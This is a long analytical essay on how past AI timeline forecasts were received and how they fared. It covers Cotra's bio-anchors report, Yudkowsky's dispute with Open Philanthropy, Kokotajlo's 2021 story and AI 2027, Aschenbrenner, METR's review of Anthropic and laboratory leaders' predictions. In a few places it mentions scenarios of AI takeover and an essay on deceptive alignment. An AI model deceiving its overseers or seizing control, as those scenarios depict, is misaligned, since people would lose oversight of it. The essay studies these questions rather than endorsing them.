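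Holden Karnofsky's account is unusual because he was one of the people who dismissed the idea. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later led Open Philanthropy. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he recalls first hearing Yudkowsky's arguments in 2007. He thought very powerful AI was possible and that the subject deserved more serious attention than it was getting. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the arguments, and many people he spoke to found them "wacky" and "silly". He assumed the experts had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state.

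Karnofsky also had his own reasons. Staff at Yudkowsky's institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), seemed to think they might build general AI well before anyone else. In 2012 he published a long critique of the institute. He guessed that the experts' unstated objection was that future AI would work as a tool, which gives people information, rather than as an agent, which pursues goals on its own.

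Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues mostly had no concrete reason for dismissing the risks, but were uninterested or worried that discussing the subject would make them look unserious. When *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky expected researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of praise, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed with its central concern, and friends told Karnofsky that many of its points were new to their colleagues. No one raised the objection he had guessed at, and he concluded that the hidden counterarguments had never existed.

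This is good evidence that many researchers had not engaged with the arguments. Karnofsky wrote it in 2016, long before ChatGPT, so later progress can't have influenced his memory. However, the arguments they had neglected were mainly about danger. A researcher who had never thought about how to control a superhuman machine might still have had a considered view on when one would be built.

Karnofsky also found the message of *Superintelligence* very similar to what MIRI had been arguing for years without much success. Bostrom was an Oxford professor published by a university press, while Yudkowsky was self-taught. Bostrom also wrote more carefully, by Karnofsky's account, and his book appeared when recent successes with neural networks had made researchers more excited about AI. If the arguments were nearly the same, any of these differences could explain why the book was received differently,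 without a bias against early dates.

Some evidence suggests that researchers could give very late dates without having to defend them. Andrew Ng, a leading researcher, said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, and that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky thought Ng could be right about some kinds of advanced AI, but couldn't find a systematic argument for the view. A well-known researcher who predicted human-level AI within ten years would probably have faced more questions. But the comparison is imperfect, because Ng was mainly explaining his choice of work and admitted he didn't know the date.

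### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a good test case because it published its reasoning and was probably the largest funder of AI safety research. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused the organisation and effective altruists in Oxford of holding badly mistaken views about AI. He said that these views controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy promoted them at the expense of "saner beliefs".

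Yudkowsky was referring to the views that human-level AI was probably at least thirty years away and that the chance of it destroying humanity was 10% or less. His main example for timelines was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. He said staff had told him that such reports represented the organisation's outlook and would affect MIRI's chances of getting funding.

He invited people to prove him wrong but set a demanding standard. He wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT's release, people who expected general AI sooner and feared it more had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Tolerating dissent or inviting dissenters to speak was not enough. He also didn't accept hedged statements such as a 10% chance of general AI by 2036. He compared this to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink within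 a week, just as a few passengers start moving towards the lifeboats.

#### How Cotra reached 2050

Cotra tried to forecast "transformative AI", which she defined as software that would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. This means roughly that the world economy would grow by 20 to 30% a year if people used the software wherever it was profitable.

She first asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used six estimates, most of which drew on biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she split 90% of the probability among them and left 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. The "horizon" of a task in the table is roughly how long a system must work on it before getting feedback on whether it did well.

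| Basis of the estimate | Weight | Calculations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Time for better methods to halve the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Neural network trained on short-horizon tasks | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
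| Neural network trained on medium-horizon tasks | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Neural network trained on long-horizon tasks | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| Computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

The smallest of these estimates is about 30,000 times the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the largest is ten trillion times the smallest. Cotra then used trends in chip prices and in companies' willingness to spend to project how much computation a developer could afford each year. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the share of her estimates that a developer could afford by then.

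The median was about 2050. Scott Alexander's summary, which the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra* reprints, gives a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

One of the most important assumptions was how quickly better methods would reduce the computation needed. Cotra's main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match an image-recognition program from 2012 had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Over ten years, the requirement falls by a factor of about 10 if it halves every three years, 32 if every two years, and 180 if every 16 months.

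When Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, she asked people not to circulate its key graphs widely and said that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". But the report soon became prominent. In 2021 Karnofsky published a summary for general readers, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, and called Cotra's forecast the one he found most informative, with some caveats. Yudkowsky is therefore right that Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's leader, promoted the report.

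It is less clear that this meant promoting slow forecasts. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is arguably an easier milestone than the tenfold acceleration in economic growth that Cotra was forecasting. Cotra expected faster progress than most researchers did, and her forecast was slow only compared with those of Yudkowsky and others who expected AI very soon.

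The forecast has not failed either. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, replied to Yudkowsky that 2050 was still a reasonable median date for the arrival of software that could double the world economy in about four years. His own median was around 2045.

#### The critique of 2021 and its reception

Yudkowsky published a long criticism of the report in December 2021. He argued that evolution and engineers solve problems in such different ways that the computation brains use is a poor guide to what machines will need. He later summed up his message to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He added that if she insisted he say which way she was wrong, her dates were too late.

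Open Philanthropy did not ignore Yudkowsky's critique. Karnofsky published a reply about three weeks later. Alexander wrote a long essay that went through both sides and said Cotra's report had slightly changed his views. Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks his critique had almost no effect on Open Philanthropy. He says he expected this and so made little further effort to persuade the organisation.

In the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at a university AI safety centre funded by Open Philanthropy explained why the critique didn't persuade him. He said people had compared the performance of other human inventions with that of their natural counterparts, and the gap was often similar enough across inventions to be somewhat useful. He admitted that this evidence was thin. It came from an eight-page document, and he wanted someone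 to add more inventions and check whether the gap was also steady in 1950 or 2000. But he thought the other ways of forecasting AI were even worse.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who became one of the best-known forecasters of rapid progress, also found the report useful. He changed the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet to the values he thought most likely and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that a method which can give 2030 as easily as 2050 only restates the user's intuition. Kokotajlo agreed that people fit models to their intuitions, but he remembered his own intuitions changing as he worked with the spreadsheet. If he remembers correctly, the report helped to produce an early forecast, although Yudkowsky says it crowded such forecasts out.

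Some readers suspected that Cotra had chosen her date to sound respectable. One of them pointed out, in a discussion on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, that her 2022 revision, to about 2040, moved in the same direction as general opinion. He also noted that she changed several parts of the model at once, so she must have had some freedom to reach an earlier date in 2020. Alexander had considered this explanation but found it less likely after looking into the report. Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one of its kind that Cotra could have relied on, and Alexander thought even their faster rate would have given a date far too late. The suspicion is hard to test because either social pressure or an honest mistake could have produced the same date.

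#### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's early statements answer part of Yudkowsky's charge. In 2015 Muehlhauser gave a 70% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would arrive between 10 and 120 years later (*What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*). In May 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He wrote that this view was important to the organisation's decision to give AI such high priority, though it would probably have worked on AI anyway. In a later note defining "transformative AI", Open Philanthropy acknowledged that many people would find its view of how likely such AI was "very contentious".

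Buck Shlegeris, who founded the research group Redwood Research, argued in the LessWrong discussion that a 10% chance of an event can justify as much spending as a 50% chance if the event is important enough and few others are preparing for it. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work that would matter most if AI arrived within thirty years and was more dangerous than Yudkowsky's summary of the organization's views implied. Many staff believed such scenarios were easier to influence. He said they would have made very different grants if they had simply planned for AI arriving after 2050.

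Karnofsky, who oversaw this work from 2016 to 2022, replied that he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a share and how to limit the risk, but doesn't need a precise forecast of its price. He thought some advice from people who predicted very early dates would have made his decisions worse. Many wanted more money for technical research on controlling AI and less for work on policy, and some wanted him to give money away as fast as possible.

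Karnofsky conceded part of the criticism. In 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. By late 2025 he thought it more likely than not by about 2031. But he said he knew of very few people who had published forecasts that were as specific as his and more accurate. He credited Kokotajlo with one, and said that Yudkowsky's statements implying early dates tended to be vague.

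Yudkowsky was not fully persuaded. He replied that it depended on whether people would have taken MIRI more or less seriously if Open Philanthropy hadn't existed. He also thought that when funders say AI is probably decades away, researchers write papers that suit that belief and do more harm than good. Shlegeris noticed that this was a different complaint. Yudkowsky had originally asked whether people who forecast early dates influenced the grants, but his reply was about how the funder's public tone affected everyone else.

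Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI, giving it $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million over three years in 2017. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered amounts up to $1.5 million for the first grant and chose the lowest partly because of the signal it would send. He had also heard that academics told its staff that MIRI were cranks and that associating with them would look bad. This account is second-hand but consistent with the grants. Open Philanthropy kept some distance from Yudkowsky's institute but still supported it, so the institute was not ignored, even though its views were in the minority.

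Most of the people defending Open Philanthropy had worked for it, received money from it or advised it, and Yudkowsky runs an institute that wanted more of its money. A list of grants showing how soon AI would have to arrive for each one's work to be useful would be better evidence than anyone's memory, but nobody in the discussion produced one.

#### The essay contest

Yudkowsky also cited Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) invited essays that might change the organisation's views on either the probability of general AI by January 2043 or the chance that losing control of it would lead to an existential catastrophe, if it was developed by 2070. Yudkowsky said that all the prize money predictably went to people who argued for later dates and lower risk.

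He is broadly right about the winners. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists six essays that shared $225,000. One argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within thirty years. The other five were mainly about how dangerous AI would be, with titles such as *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters expected slower progress and less danger than Open Philanthropy did.

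Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every conclusion. When readers of the announcement on the forum asked whether Open Philanthropy had become less worried, he answered that the entries hadn't changed the judges' views much. The judges had been looking for the best challenges to those views, so he wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical of the risks. That search explains why the winners disagreed with Open Philanthropy but not why they all disagreed in the same direction, since an essay arguing for AI by 2027 would also have been a challenge.

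The contest received 135 entries, but the organisers haven't published how many argued that Open Philanthropy should be more worried. If 20 did and the judges had picked six winners at random, there would be about a 37% chance that none of the 20 won. If half the entries did, the chance would be about 1.5%. The result could therefore be unremarkable or strong evidence of bias, depending on the unpublished number. Only one winning essay was mainly about dates, so the contest provides little evidence of how the judges treated forecasts of rapid progress.

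Yudkowsky then suggested that the superforecasters themselves might have sensed what answers the funder wanted. One commenter replied that, in that case, the superforecasters would have predicted faster progress, because Open Philanthropy's staff expected it. Cotra had foreseen billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while the superforecasters' cost forecasts were far too low. Open Philanthropy also did not fund the tournament specifically, although it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later work in December 2022. Yudkowsky partly accepted the simpler explanation that the superforecasters had honestly been wrong.

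#### Whether Yudkowsky's own dates were better

Yudkowsky assumes in his complaint that his view was sounder. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, although he said at the time that the bet wasn't very serious. In December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten. A child conceived that month would start kindergarten in about September 2028.

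One commenter took these remarks to mean that Yudkowsky's median date for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy without people was between 2028 and 2030. He guessed that Cotra's 2020 forecast implied a date of about 2056. He thought Yudkowsky's forecast would look better than Cotra's if such an AI arrived before 2037, and worse if it arrived later. He put the chance of its arriving by 2037 at about 55%, which left Yudkowsky only slightly ahead.

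Yudkowsky replied that he had really held that nobody knew the date. The commenter thought this was unfair to Cotra, because Yudkowsky had criticised her date at length but had rarely objected in public to people who expected AI even sooner than he seemed to. A forecaster who refuses to give a date risks less embarrassment later but gives a funder less to act on.

### What people believed in private

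The Oxford researchers Yudkowsky accused had expected general AI sooner than he thought. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that in 2017 he had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing when they expected it. The medians of the eight curves were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value was 2034, 17 years ahead, which was also Ord's own median. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, said his own views on timelines at the time had been wrong, but that he didn't speak for everyone in Oxford.

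MacAskill also recalled "the Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", as he called it, when a couple of leading AI safety researchers began arguing that general AI might be five years away. He thought they were remarkably insightful about the importance of making models larger, but their date was too early. By his account, many others at the time, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AI in 10 to 20 years.

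Little of this reached the public. Ord described his exercise in a forum comment eight years later. Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018, where two people close to Open Philanthropy said they took early dates seriously but didn't want this known. They feared it would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. A reader wished people in this position would publish a cryptographic hash of their forecast, a string of characters that hides the text but lets them prove later what they wrote.

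Private agreement weakens the claim that influential people ignored fast forecasts, but it also means that what these organisations published was misleading. Someone reading only their publications might have concluded that serious people expected AI around 2050, when some of the organisations' own staff and advisers expected it around 2034. Tom Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy, which argued for shorter timelines than Cotra's, came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who worked on it said the basic model had existed since at least December 2021 and the final report was almost ready well before ChatGPT's release. The delay therefore looks more like slow reviewing than suppression.

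### Why a journalist dismissed the forecasts in 2015

Dylan Matthews, who reported on effective altruism for Vox, has described how he once dismissed these ideas. In 2015 he attended a conference where most of the conversations were about the risks of AI. He then wrote an article saying he feared that the movement, which could do a great deal for poor people and animals, was being distracted by a technology that didn't exist. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he wrote that he had been wrong.

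Matthews gives two main reasons for his mistake. First, he assumed that if AI were about to become so important, large institutions would be preparing for it. Computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be planning for a shock. None of this was happening, so he took the small group of worried people less seriously. Karnofsky had made a similar inference in 2007. Second, Matthews disliked anything that resembled futurism. He could take driverless cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but an AI that could outsmart people required him to imagine too many steps.

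In one respect, his account supports the premise that the forecasters were ignored, because he rejected their forecasts based on what other people seemed to think, not on a flaw he had found. But he did listen to the forecasters, wrote about them in a national publication and provoked a public argument.

His conclusion is harder to accept. He now trusts this community much more, partly because several people he met in 2015 became influential. He names Shlegeris, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of Anthropic's Claude models. But he admits that he doesn't remember everyone he spoke to, and he is more likely to remember those who became successful. The three were all open to the possibility that AI would soon become very important, but they didn't all share a forecast, and two of them weren't yet working full-time on AI safety. He also now has a professional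 connection to the subject through his job at Coefficient Giving.

Matthews cites the Extropians as an example of speculation that went badly wrong, but his new rule would have led people in 1995 to trust them.

### The comparison that is missing

People rightly dismissed many forecasts of rapid progress, such as Yudkowsky's date of about 2010 and Hall's of 2021. But they could have used the same rule of thumb to dismiss a forecast that turned out well.

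Suppose experts dismiss 90% of forecasts from people without academic standing, regardless of the date predicted. Of 100 forecasts of rapid progress from such people, 10 turn out to be right. On average, the experts will have dismissed nine of the 10 correct forecasts and 81 of the 90 incorrect ones. A historian who studies only the correct forecasts will find nine that were dismissed and may conclude that the experts were biased against early dates, even though they dismissed forecasts of later dates at the same rate.

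The treatment of forecasters who expected slow progress also suggests that people dismissed whichever view was unpopular at the time. AI researchers dismissed Dreyfus when the field's founders were most confident. By 2005 opinion had shifted, and people who predicted early dates found it harder to get a hearing in universities.

A study could test this with the collections of dated forecasts that AI Impacts and MIRI have assembled. Researchers would take every forecast published before 2013, whatever its date, and record how much attention it received over the next five years. They could count academic citations, press coverage, invitations to speak, grants and published replies, and separate the replies that gave reasons from those that only mocked. They would also record the forecaster's academic standing when the forecast appeared. Raters would then judge the quality of each argument from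 a copy with the dates removed. A simple model would be:

attention = a + b × fast + c × standing + d × quality of argument + e × year published

Here "fast" is 1 for forecasters who predicted an early date and 0 for those who predicted a late one. If b is clearly negative, forecasters with early dates received less attention than similar people with later dates. If b is close to zero, their weaker arguments or lack of standing explain the neglect.

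Researchers could detect only a large bias with the available data. Armstrong and Sotala's collection, for example, has only 95 forecasts. If about half predicted rapid progress and researchers simply compared how many in each half received a reasoned reply, the gap would have to be roughly 30 percentage points for them to have a good chance of detecting it. The comparison could also mislead because people tend to publish early dates rather than late ones, and the few who published late dates may have been unusual.

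An experiment would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could send AI experts the same essay with its forecast date randomly set to 2035 or 2085, and ask whether they would cite it, reply to it or fund its author. The study would need about 350 people for each version to detect a difference between 40% and 30% saying yes. But it would measure the attitudes of today's experts, and predicting an early date is much more respectable now than it was in 2005.

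Foundations' archives may hold better evidence about the past, because they include unfunded proposals that nobody outside the foundations has read. Open Philanthropy could start by publishing how many of the 135 entries in its essay contest argued for earlier dates and how the judges scored them.

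## What inside knowledge adds to an outsider's forecast

The fourth premise compares the early forecasters with people today who disagree with most experts and also have inside knowledge of the AI laboratories. A forecaster can disagree with most experts without having inside knowledge, and vice versa.

| | Had seen unpublished laboratory work | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with most experts | Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, 2022 to 2024 | Kokotajlo in 2021; Shane Legg in 2009 |
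| Broadly agreed with them | Andrew Ng at Baidu, 2015 | A typical university researcher in the 2023 survey |

Ng was chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu when he made his remark about overpopulation on Mars. Working inside a large laboratory did not lead him to predict an early date for AI that can do any human intellectual task. Ten years later, *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of dated forecasts, quotes him as still expecting such AI to be "decades away or longer".

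Access to inside information might be evidence that a forecaster knows something experts don't, depending on what the access reveals and how long the advantage lasts. Disagreeing with experts is not evidence of such knowledge.

### How far ahead an insider can see

People inside an AI laboratory see how models perform before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff knew roughly what the model could do about seven months before the public. The lead may be shorter now that companies release models more often. Insiders also know their company's spending plans, which cover a longer period because a large data centre takes a year or more to build, but companies announce many of these plans to investors. Insiders know which research ideas look promising too, though many of these fail when developers try them on larger models.

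If an insider can see six months ahead, that covers half of a one-year forecast but less than 3% of an eighteen-year forecast like Legg's. For the rest, the insider has to rely on public trends in chips, spending and benchmark scores. Inside access helps even less with predicting elections, wars or how employers will react, since a laboratory has no special information about them. The main exception is the company's own revenue.

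Kokotajlo's changing timelines give a rough idea of how much inside access affected his forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median dates for general AI, meaning AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2018 his date was around 2070, a figure reconstructed from his 30% chance by 2040. By November 2020, before he had worked at an AI company, it was 2030. After he joined OpenAI in 2022, it moved from 2029 to 2027, and he wrote that December that most of the change in his views had come from public information. What he saw at OpenAI therefore explains at most two of the 43 years by which his date had moved.

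### Kokotajlo's forecast of 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described how AI might develop in each of the next five years. Kokotajlo wrote an account of 2022, then wrote each later year as if the earlier accounts had come true. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and had no access to unreleased models.

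Five years later, Collier (2026) reviewed with him how his predictions had turned out, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table combines their assessment with other evidence.

| Year in the story | What Kokotajlo wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that people pay to use | Right, within a few months |
| 2023 | Revenue covers the cost of training within about a year | Right |
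| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | About right |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips | Right, but American export controls began in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong; it got worse |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong |
| 2025 | Developers gain more from running models for longer, in organised groups, than from making them bigger | Largely right |
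| 2025 | AI matches human experts at the board game Diplomacy | Three years too slow |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Right, but too low |
| 2026 | AI has not sped up world economic growth | Right so far |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda surges and the internet splits into political territories | Wrong |

He also got some of the causes wrong. Kokotajlo expected developers to make useful agents by training language models on games, with Diplomacy as the breakthrough, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He told Collier that he had not worked out how expensive it would be for a model to process video games, or how little revenue this would bring in. He also wrongly predicted, in passing, that Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election.

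*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) independently grades 35 predictions from the first three years. The reviewer marked 19 fully right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share marked fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The reviewer spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, so another person could easily reach different totals. For example, one prediction was that 2024 would bring nothing substantially bigger than the models of 2023. The reviewer thought it was among the most impressive, but Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models.

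Even so, this is a remarkable record for such a detailed story. Kokotajlo said he had simply asked what the obvious next step was for the technology of 2021, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He forecast the growth of models by extrapolating trends from the work of Ajeya Cotra, whose own median date for transformative AI was about 2050. It is hard to say how much better he did than another well-informed person would have, because hardly anyone else published a comparable story, although he had invited critics to produce one.

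The published story also ended in 2026, before the AI takeover in Kokotajlo's unfinished draft for 2027. He expected the singularity by about 2029. He later worried that readers who thought such things were decades away had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading. The story's success up to 2026 is good evidence that he understood how chatbots would turn into agents, but much weaker evidence about what agents will become.

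### Aschenbrenner's essay of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the spring of 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) summarises its predictions as general AI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and an inevitable arms race between the United States and China.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts of spending have done well. He projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, which many people thought was wild. Matthews reports that the actual figure was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion, so the projection was too low by a fifth or more. Aschenbrenner also argued that only natural gas could power the largest American data centres, despite the technology companies' climate pledges. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta later ordered ten gas plants for a site planned at 7.5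 gigawatts.

Aschenbrenner's record on international politics is less clear. He advised against building the most important data centres in the Gulf, but companies began building a site in the United Arab Emirates that is planned to reach five gigawatts. This doesn't count as a failed forecast, because he was giving advice. His forecast of an arms race is harder to judge. The American government has restricted chip exports, but the Chinese government has at times discouraged its own companies from buying advanced American chips, which is unexpected from a country racing to build general AI.

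Aschenbrenner's forecast of general AI by 2027 is still unresolved. He called it "strikingly plausible", which could mean 20% or 70%, so nobody will be able to score the forecast precisely. Harris's evaluation also deserves some caution, because Harris wrote only the prompts and had the AI model Claude check the claims and another model criticise the results.

Inside knowledge could have helped Aschenbrenner forecast spending, since OpenAI's staff had reason to know how much computing power the company wanted. But four years earlier, Cotra had forecast billion-dollar training runs from public trends.

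### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo was the only one of the five who had worked at OpenAI. A summary reposted by Manuel lists "experience at OpenAI" among the scenario's sources, along with trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback and earlier forecasting successes.

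*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Todd and Nardo, 2026) gives later results.

| Measure | In the scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
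| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| China centralises its AI laboratories | By mid-2026 | Not by December 2026 |

Kokotajlo's group estimated in February 2026 that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has full coding automation at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take:

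21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

The date then becomes the end of 2027, and superintelligence arrives in mid-2029. But the percentage depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged them by category, such as revenue or computing power. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was growing roughly on schedule. By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%.

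#### The most likely year and the median

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for general AI to arrive. The title led many people to think they were confident it would arrive that year, which is a much stronger claim. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of a later arrival is 70%, and the median is in 2029.

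When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for general AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Their co-author Scott Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In January 2026 several newspapers compared the year the forecasters had originally considered most likely with their new medians, which made the shift in their forecasts look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had become about two and a half years later, moving to the end of 2030. AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not reported the old medians prominently.

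The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, all the group's forecasters moved their estimates of when AI research would be automated to 2027, mainly because of evidence from inside Anthropic.

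### An outside look inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, the evaluation group METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

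METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, based on an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

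Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One way to get such a figure is to take 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

They put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November, which is a logarithmic score of −3.2 or worse if METR is right. With METR's low figure of 1.3, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only 1.2, which would be much less surprising. They now think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by the end of that year.

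Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Its staff therefore had roughly the information that led Lifland and Kokotajlo to change their forecasts, about three months before the two forecasters had it.

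METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence as open to several interpretations. Even with inside access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Knowing how fast progress is now also doesn't show whether that pace will last.

### What laboratory leaders predicted

Leaders of AI companies have the most inside access. As a group, they predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, according to Todd's comparison, but their individual forecasts differ a great deal. Most of the forecasts below come from *2025 in AI predictions*.

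| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single person in 2025 | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Too fast |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | 2025 | AI acting over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026 | Almost certainly too fast |
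| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic | 2025 | Models working alone for eight hours by mid-2026 | Roughly right |
| OpenAI | 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | Too slow |
| Anthropic | 2025 | AI matching Nobel winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 | Nearly due |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | General AI probably before January 2029 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 | AI that can devise theories like relativity in about three to five years | Open |

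Amodei's forecast about code had not come true by its deadline, but AI now writes much of the code at the leading laboratories, so he seems to have been right about the direction but too early. The forecast by Schrittwieser, a researcher rather than a leader, did well if occasional failure is acceptable, but METR's best published result at 80% reliability was still only 3.1 hours in May.

OpenAI's forecast is the best evidence on whether access to unreleased models helps. The company expected its systems to make very small discoveries in 2026, but in September of that year it released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. People who could see the unreleased models, and had commercial reasons to sound optimistic, still badly underestimated what those models would do in mathematics within a year or so. Eric Schmidt, who had stopped running Google in 2011, was one of the few to get this right.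 In July 2025 he said world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, a prediction the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Anthropic expected that by early 2027, AI would be able to match Nobel winners in most fields, use any computer program a person can, and work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this claim more precise and gave it about a 6% chance. The results in mathematics make the forecast look more likely than it did then, but models would have to improve very quickly at other kinds of research for it to come true in the little time left.

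These examples can't give a reliable success rate. The collection is a convenience sample, and its compiler warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. Musk and Amodei also speak in public far more often than most forecasters, so they have more chances to make wrong predictions that people remember.

### Money, secrecy and shared opinions

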